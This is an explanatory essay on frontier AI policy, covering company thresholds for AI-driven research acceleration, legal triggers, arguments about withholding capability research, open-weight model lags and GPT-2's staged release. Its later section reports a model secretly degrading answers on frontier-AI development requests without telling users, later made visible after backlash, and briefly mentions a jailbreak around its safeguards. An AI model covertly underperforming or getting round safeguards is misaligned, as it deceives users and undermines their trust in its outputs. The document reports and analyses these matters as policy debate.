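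The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no one, including teams backed by powerful states, malicious employees and even the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Developers should also show that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone, and its own commitments are more limited.

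| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, AI analysis of logs from all critical development work, alignment assessments and better internal testing of safeguards | Planned for this threshold, mostly as public goals instead of hard commitments |
| Outside review of the next risk report | If the report covers a "highly capable" model and so much is redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions |
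| Approval of the risk report by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company | If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers |
| Delaying development | If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with one have contained the risk |

The rule on outside review is one of the firmest of these, but it may not have applied yet. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic declared that the company had met this threshold based on expected progress, but it had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it. On a literal reading, Anthropic therefore had no model that counted as highly capable. It could remove the doubt by commissioning a review anyway.

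The commitments to delay extend to models that Anthropic will develop imminently, but they depend on evidence about competitors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, about four months of progress at the recent rate, so it would be hard to show that no rival was close. It would be even harder to show that every rival had contained the risk, since companies keep much of what they do private. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

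According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration, the company met its roadmap goal for internal testing. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the system's results with those of outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July policy as its newest version. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next one was due by February 2027.

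The declaration therefore obliged Anthropic to explain itself and continue improving its safeguards, and it did not oblige the company to pause.

### A company as its own judge

A company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold has reasons to interpret the evidence in its own favor, because a crossing can bring costs, delays and bad publicity. Anthropic's record gives this concern some support. In February it counted a missing answer as a no, and in August it described an estimate just under 2 as "not yet" 2, both of which made the threshold look further away. The July revision also made the threshold harder to meet, although it mainly concerned companies with a steady pace, which Anthropic did not have.

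Anthropic has several protections against this. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The Trust can also request an outside review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its longer assessment.

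These protections worked to some extent, since METR found and published the flaws in both reports. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation each time. For the February review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. METR hoped that in future Anthropic would only be able to make redactions, and by November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

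Anthropic's eventual declaration is some evidence against the objection, but it came five days after METR's assessment and in a prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. It also placed relatively little burden on the company, because no pause followed. Stronger consequences for crossing a threshold give a company more reason to interpret evidence in its own favor, which increases the need for an outside judge.

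### Noise and false alarms

Estimates of acceleration have a wide margin of error, so a company can cross a threshold without anyone knowing. With estimates for Anthropic ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, nobody could identify the day the true figure passed 2.

The usual remedy is to set the alarm lower. With a standard deviation of 0.33, a company that wanted to be 95% sure of being below 2 would have to act once its estimate reached

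2 − (1.645 × 0.33) ≈ 1.46

Under that rule, Anthropic's private estimate would have triggered the alarm by August. But the rule is prone to false alarms. If the true speed-up were only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, the estimate would still exceed 1.46 about one time in three. That error rate might be acceptable if the alarm leads to an outside review, but a company would be reluctant to stop training on such evidence.

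It may be better to use several thresholds, with less demanding measures at the lower ones and more demanding measures at the higher ones. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. Its early policy had a sixfold safety buffer in its testing rules, but the company dropped this in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. Uncertainty about the right size is a weak reason to have no fixed margin, since an approximate one still gives some warning. The current policy instead relies on the words "expect" and "plausible", which allow an early alarm but leave the timing to the company's judgement.

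### Thresholds that only inform

It is fair to ask why anyone should have a threshold if crossing it changes little. Anthropic has promised to pause only in narrow circumstances. The statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments.

Anthropic replies that pausing alone could make the world less safe. This is somewhat persuasive if rivals are only months behind, because a short pause would give them the lead without removing the danger. It is less persuasive as an objection to promising to pause if others do, and Anthropic has made only a limited version of that promise. For example, the company could offer to match any competitor that agreed to a slowdown with inspections, without first requiring strong evidence that every competitor was safe.

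Investors can still use the information to price the risk, legislators to hold hearings, and employees to decide whether to stay. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. But if the main purpose of a threshold is to inform, the announcement has to be prompt and accurate. The August report did poorly by that standard, because the public learned only in November how close the company's private estimate had been.

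### Triggers in law

Laws could have an outside body judge whether a developer has crossed a threshold and make the consequence binding, but none of the main ones sets a level of research acceleration at which a developer must stop. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act mostly use computing power to decide which developers they cover, and the two American laws also use company size. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for all three.

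California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, comes closest to the subject through its rules on internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A developer that put a self-improvement threshold in that framework would be legally required to follow it. But Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law.

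The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, refers to self-improvement more directly. It defines artificial superintelligence partly by a system's potential ability to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could escape human control. However, the bill uses training compute to decide which systems must undergo government evaluation, so a developer could tell whether its system was covered without measuring self-improvement.

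Anthropic's proposal to Congress also sets its threshold by harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, under which the government could block models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A model that doubled the pace of AI research would meet such a test only if someone could show that it threatened harm on that scale. That may be difficult to show before the stronger models it helps to build exist.

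A trigger based on research automation could take effect earlier, but legislators would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require, both of which Lorica identifies as open questions for regulation. They would also need access to the data. Training compute is easier to put into law because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas measuring an acceleration of 2 requires a baseline, an index and records that only the company holds.

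## The argument for limiting publication of capability research

A threshold binds only the developers who have adopted it or whom a law covers. Once one of them publishes a better training method, every other developer can use it, including those who have promised nothing. Some researchers therefore want to limit the publication of research that makes AI more capable. Their argument needs four premises:

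1. Publishing a method makes other people's systems more capable, sooner than they would otherwise have been.
2. At the margin, faster or more widespread capability does more harm than good.
3. Withholding the method delays its spread long enough to matter, even though other people may discover it, leak it or take it with them to a new job.
4. The delay is worth what it costs science, outside scrutiny and competition.

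The argument depends on all four premises, so doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only a 41% chance.

### What publication gives to rivals

Publication clearly spreads capability. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and nearly every leading language model since then has used it. Smaller advances matter too. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a training method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth

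log 2 / log 9 ≈ 0.32 years

or about 3.8 months of progress, to any developer that adopts it.

Not everyone can use a published capability result. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to have found it themselves. A paper's central idea is most useful to strong teams that nearly found it. Code helps weaker teams more, since strong ones can write their own, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A way to make huge training runs cheaper is therefore very useful to a rival company but almost useless to a criminal gang, at least until some company releases the resulting model.

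Withholding an individual paper is more certain to slow progress than restricting publication across the whole industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks one developer's choice to publish more would probably speed up the field (*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017). But if every developer had to publish, companies would profit less from their discoveries and might invest less in making them. By the same reasoning, industry-wide secrecy could attract investment that partly makes up for the loss of shared ideas.

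### Speed, rivalry and control

People disagree much more about whether the extra capability does harm. Bostrom considers separately how openness affects the speed of AI development, the closeness of the race, and who controls the outcome.

Faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner but leaves less time to prepare for its dangers. Which effect matters more depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year, so someone who gives priority to people alive today has a reason to hurry if advanced AI would lengthen their lives, while someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom considers both effects fairly weak because a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

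He worries more about how close the race is. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are near the front. If making a powerful system safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. Having more rivals also makes it less likely that everyone will wait. If each team independently has a 90% chance of being willing to wait, the chance that all of them will is 73% with three teams and 35% with ten. Close competition also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or more expensive to run. Anthropic's promise to delay development depends partly on how close its competitors are, so a published method that brings them closer makes the promise less likely to apply.

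Openness could either spread control of AI or concentrate it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it alone. Openness does make such a monopoly less likely. But Bostrom points out that if the algorithms are freely available, influence depends on who owns the computers, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. If computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness instead gives small groups a better chance of supplying it. Training a leading model in 2026 takes an enormous number of chips, so the present seems closer to the case where influence depends on owning computers. Publishing training methods would then strengthen a handful of other large developers more than it would strengthen the public.

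### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether a publication helps people who want to misuse AI more than it helps people who want to stop them. People in this debate had often borrowed their answer from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to repair it. This often works well because programmers can typically write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw without the publication.

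Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Plans for a uranium centrifuge help a country make a nuclear bomb but don't help anyone design a bunker to withstand one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it tends to exploit social habits instead of code. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. That worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change the habit. The defenders are also sometimes large technology companies whose own AI researchers could have found the published result without help, so publication helps them less than it helps attackers.

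Detecting AI-generated material is the obvious defence, but it has to be extremely accurate. In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing methods were in the low to mid 90s. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, so 84% of the posts it flags are by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% would be. Publishing the detector can also help attackers, who can use it to discard any text it would catch.

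Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, not races between developers or the ordinary benefits of science, so it supports only part of the claim that more capability does harm.

They treated software as the easy case, but AI has since made it harder. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have always been able to use a published fix to locate the flaw. When an AI model can cheaply turn that fix into an attack, users who have not yet received the update are much more exposed.

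### Evidence of harm so far

The spread of capable open-weight models partly tests whether wider access does harm. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and warned that the consequences could be severe if hacking skills like the model's spread. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 reached the same level a few months later. After its weights had been public for more than a month, he argued that little had changed. He also argued that even releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have led to more attacks without creating a new level of risk.

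He wrote this shortly before "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that included one in the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. His evidence has a gap: nobody released an open-weight Mythos in April, so defenders had several months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared. A calm September could mean that the fears were exaggerated or that the preparation worked.

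A biological attack could do far more damage. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that expected toll comes from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The essay still concludes that the benefits are probably larger, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep more powerful AI under control, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do.

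This conclusion depends on a tiny change in the risk of human extinction. A hundred thousand people are 0.00125% of eight billion, so lowering that risk by 0.00125 percentage points would save a hundred thousand lives on average. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and an equally small increase in the risk, perhaps because more developers reached dangerous capabilities, would reverse the conclusion.

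The essay itself argues that releasing weights will probably become harmful once models can spread and maintain themselves, or can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times. Kwa estimates researcher uplift for mid-2026 at about 2.5, which implies a speed-up of roughly 1.6 times if labour and experiments matter equally. That figure is for Anthropic's models, but the best open-weight models are only months behind. By the essay's standard, the case against releasing the most capable weights is considerably stronger than it was in 2025.

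### GPT-2 and the limits of withholding

The best-documented attempt to slow the spread of an AI system is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and published a paper about it, but withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It also withheld code and the training data (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). It then released versions with more and more parameters, or weights.

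| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What other people did |
|---|---|---|
| February | The paper and a model with 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | Researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model, and held back its largest versions |
| August | 774 million parameters | Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters; more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
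| Between August and November | | Two master's students released a copy of the full model; others released larger models |
| 5 November | The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters | |

The two students were at Brown University and had no earlier experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and report results similar to OpenAI's on most of their tests. They adapted code that the Grover team had published. That team had been cautious about releasing its largest models, but its code was enough for others to reproduce the model OpenAI had withheld.

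Withholding the full model therefore kept a comparable one from the public for six to nine months. For most of that time, the delay depended on voluntary restraint, because several groups could have ended it. Such restraint is fragile. If six groups can reproduce a result and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or 26%.

Each group can then reason that its own restraint is pointless because someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because it lets everyone use everyone else as an excuse. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for someone designing a shared rule, but it is a less convincing guide for a laboratory that knows its competitors will ignore the rule, because the laboratory would give up the benefits of publishing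 and the result would come out anyway.

GPT-2 is also an easy case for the critics of withholding, because OpenAI had published the method. Many people can rebuild a system from a paper, but far fewer could have come up with the idea. Even with the paper, replication took skill. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an independent account of the same task, describes at length the confusing documentation and error messages in Google's software. Two students could not copy a leading model of 2026 for $50,000, because training one takes far more compute.

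The episode provides less evidence about whether the delay prevented any harm. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, has since said it is hard to know whether and when an imagined risk will occur, and how severe it will be. Willison (2024) quotes him as calling this "a big problem" for anyone who uses such risks to justify present policy.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a more recent measure of what withholding achieves. If Anthropic had released the weights of its best model at launch, there would have been no lag, so the actual lag shows roughly how long closed developers keep a given level of capability out of general circulation by withholding their weights and any methods they keep secret.

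On 3 December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

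Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the recent trend of 14 points a year, so the estimated lag depends on the method even within one index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot train on private questions, so public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

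The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 data analysis published by Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of two earlier models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Some of the lag is deliberate. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

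All these lags are measured from the closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delay from first internal use to general availability could be longer. Developers of open-weight models also often have fewer chips, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the delay comes from secret methods.

Those developers can catch up without reading anyone's unpublished research, by making the same discoveries themselves or by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes the large improvement in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own new designs. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation and strengthened their defences against it, and 佘 takes K3.1 Pro's gains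 since then as evidence that distillation was not the main source of progress. To the extent that distillation matters, keeping research papers secret will not prevent it, because it requires only access to the finished model.

People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. In 2017, Bostrom described the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, and the 2025 essay on open weights calls most AI companies "very leaky".

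### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, doubles every 3.6 months. Over six months it grows by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the leading developer's agents have a horizon of 27 hours, the agents of a rival six months behind have a horizon of about 8.5 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the leader's horizon would be only 1.8 times as long as the rival's. At today's pace, the best open-weight model's three-month lag also corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. The six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity would correspond to a factor of 3.2 to 3.8 if hacking skills grew at the same rate.

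These factors apply to a rival that is late with every advance, whereas a single paper usually contains one method. The method that halves the compute needed for a given result was equivalent to 3.8 months of progress. If horizons grow in proportion to effective compute, rivals without the method have horizons about half as long as they would have with it. That disadvantage lasts until they find the method or an equally good one.

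The duration of the secret depends on all the ways it can get out. Suppose that rivals would take 12 months on average to discover the method, that a leak would also take 12 months on average, and that so would a departing employee. If the three are independent and equally likely at any time, the first of them happens after an average of

12 / 3 = 4 months

Preventing all leaks would extend this to six months, and preventing both leaks and departures would extend it to twelve. Good security can therefore matter more than a decision not to publish. The calculation slightly overstates the delay from secrecy, because rivals also need time to adopt a published method. If adoption would take them a month, withholding the paper delays them by about a month less than calculated.

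AI itself may shorten these delays. If it lets rivals do research twice as fast, a discovery that used to take them six months takes three. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, the same as in six months at the old doubling time of seven months. The capability gap would be as large as before, but anyone using the delay to prepare would have half as long, and faster AI research would not make hospitals, for example, update their software twice as fast.

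A delay can be useful even if rivals always catch up. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models follow behind. If some of those tasks are dangerous, a steady lag gives defenders a chance to use each new level of capability first. But unless defenders use the time to make improvements, such as better screening of DNA orders or faster software updates, the delay would mostly postpone the harm.

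### What secrecy costs

Limiting publication does harm mainly by making it harder for researchers to check one another's results, build on them and avoid repeating the same work. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. They acknowledge that little research has examined the economic effects of open-weight AI in particular.

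Withholding a result temporarily gives up only part of these benefits. If a method would save other developers $1 billion a year and they find it six months late, they lose about $500 million, plus whatever they spent rediscovering it. The benefits and harms of withholding tend to shrink together as the delay gets shorter. Someone who believes that AI secrets last only a few weeks has good reason to doubt that withholding helps, but cannot also claim that it does great damage to science.

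The loss of scrutiny can be more serious, because it does not depend on how soon a rival finds the method. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness lets outsiders see what projects a laboratory is pursuing, which they need to know to hold it accountable. Bostrom thinks outsiders may be especially valuable for safety, because a developer can wrongly believe for a long time that its system is safe, whereas tests would quickly show that it had overestimated the system's capability.

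However, outsiders can sometimes do this work without the recipe. Many safety experiments need access to a model's weights, or to a version without safeguards, and a company can grant that to selected researchers. The 2025 essay concedes that better access of this kind would make open weights much less valuable for safety. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models of the time anyway and preferred smaller ones, which are less dangerous to release.

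Withholding research also protects a company's profits, so its secrecy is poor evidence that it is acting for safety. This does not make the safety argument wrong. Government limits would avoid that conflict of interest, but Clark warns that governments seldom give back powers, so a limit meant for a brief dangerous period could outlast it.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers publish freely while dangerous AI is far off and stop when it comes close. Early results would have spread by then anyway, so publishing them would do little to make the final race closer. But nobody could rely on such a developer to share the benefits of advanced AI, because it would stop publishing when openness mattered most. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so people who accept this compromise have to decide whether developers should already stop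 publishing.

### Which results to withhold

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) replied to Bostrom by asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. This is a better question than whether openness is good, because the four premises can all hold for one result but not for another.

| Result | What affects the delay or the harm | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a model with dangerous skills | Few people can afford to train an equal, and nobody can recall a released copy | Strong, until an equal model is public |
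| A surprising idea that greatly speeds up AI research | Few teams would find it soon, and it strengthens everyone who has enough chips | Strong |
| Code for a method that a paper already describes | Strong teams can write their own, but weaker ones may not manage it | Moderate, if the worry is about weaker teams |
| A modest improvement in training | Rivals probably have something similar | Weak |
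| Evidence that a kind of model deceives its users | It warns everyone and gives little help in building a stronger model | Very weak |

The strongest cases for limiting publication are also the hardest to identify in advance, because a result can look like a modest improvement until someone combines it with another. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the line of work that a paper belongs to, including the improvements likely to follow. For example, one objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that users could hardly steer what it wrote, but other researchers had begun to solve that problem within months.

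Safety research can be hard to exempt from publication limits because it is often hard to separate from capability research. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else. But researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also turned language models into popular products. A method that stops agents from cheating on their tasks also makes them more useful to employers. Suppose an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, and a better way of catching its errors raises the length of task it completes 80% of the time from 6 minutes to 15. The same result could reasonably count as better oversight to a safety team and greater capability to a competitor.

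Researchers can sometimes publish a warning without the capability technique, for example by showing that a model hides its mistakes but leaving out the training change that made it more capable. When the two cannot be separated, the short lag between developers is a reason to publish both. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, a safety method that only the leading developer knows will protect that developer's systems, while nearly equal systems run without it.

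## Forms of restriction and the objections of open researchers

People who agree that some capability research should stay private can still disagree about who should decide and what should happen to anyone who disobeys. The four main forms of restriction range from the mildest, which binds only a company's own staff, to the strictest, which would bind researchers everywhere.

| Form | What it restricts | Who decides | How it is enforced |
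|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld papers | Early access to a company's findings | The company | Internal review before publication |
| Limits on use | A model's help with building other AI systems | The company that runs the model | Software that checks each request |
| Export controls | Foreigners' access to a model or technology | A national government | Licences, and penalties for supplying without one |
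| A research ban | The research itself | Governments acting together | Interviews, inspections and legal penalties |

### Papers that companies hold back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). They were meant to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

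A six-month embargo only delays a paper, but DeepMind also reportedly held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). The safety argument for limiting publication hardly applies to findings about models' weaknesses, but a company protecting its market position has reason to withhold results that would help its rivals or embarrass it.

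Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be less likely to release something like AlphaFold under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and more than two million researchers have used it. She may be too pessimistic, because the reported embargo covered generative AI. However, the stricter review seems to have applied more widely.

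In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed the general trend, saying that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some research as openly. He called this a shame but understandable. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he saw it as one of the things slowing AI down, and thought slower progress might be good. People at other leading companies tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy made no difference, because staff changed jobs so often that companies might as well publish, but neither side offered a measurement of the effect.

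According to the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki also found that 60% of those who left in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A researcher who joins a rival two months into a six-month embargo can take the main idea there four months before the paper appears. DeepMind can hardly prevent this by forbidding departing staff to take documents, because they can remember the idea.

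Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, which may have driven away people who wanted to publish. That would make an embargo partly self-defeating. The timing is weak evidence, though, because current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

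### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

A company that keeps its methods secret can still help its rivals if they use its model for their research. Anthropic tried to prevent this when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights but fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners.

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic had Fable 5 itself give worse answers without the user knowing.

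Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original description, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips, building systems that train a model across many machines, and building the software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers:

- changing the user's prompt before the model reads it
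- adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small part of the model so that it does worse on these tasks

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in every 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations the effect could have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened

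0.03 / 0.1 = 30%

of their requests. If they used it ten times as much as the average customer, the share would have been 3%.

Anthropic explained its reason in the *System Card* (2026) for the two models. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break that rule.

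The passage was on page 13 of 319, and researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert, who writes about open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, feared for researchers who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Critics also worried about academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

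Anthropic apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model sooner with few false alarms.

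Hiding a limit can make it harder to evade. Suppose someone keeps rewording a forbidden request, and the classifier catches 90% of the attempts, so one in ten gets through on average. If the limit is visible, the person knows which one. If it is hidden, they have ten answers and no easy way to tell which is the good one. But honest users whom the classifier flags by mistake also can't tell that their answers are bad, so they may build on them.

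Anthropic kept the limit but made it visible. Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests, and users were told each time. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have another Claude model answer automatically. The company warned that users might see more false alarms, so its 0.03% estimate for the hidden version was probably too low for the visible one.

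The visible version is fairly mild, because a rival still gets help from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than that model, so the rival loses that difference. Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the limit and objects only to hiding it. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, whether its motive is safety, competition or both.

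The motive for the limit affects whom it should cover. After the protest, Anthropic also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the United States and its allies had an advantage in chips and the software that runs them, and that adversaries should not use Claude to reduce it. That would be a reason to refuse a Chinese chip designer, but not an American university. Worry about careless developers would be a reason to exempt careful ones. Only protecting Anthropic's business is a reason to refuse every outsider, and a heading in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". A classifier that reads only the request can't easily tell these customers apart. To do so, Anthropic would have to vet them, as it was already planning to do for biologists.

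### The export controls that followed

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it was hard to restrict access by nationality alone, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains.

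The order was about hacking, not AI research. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says Amazon had alerted White House officials to it. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and it revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

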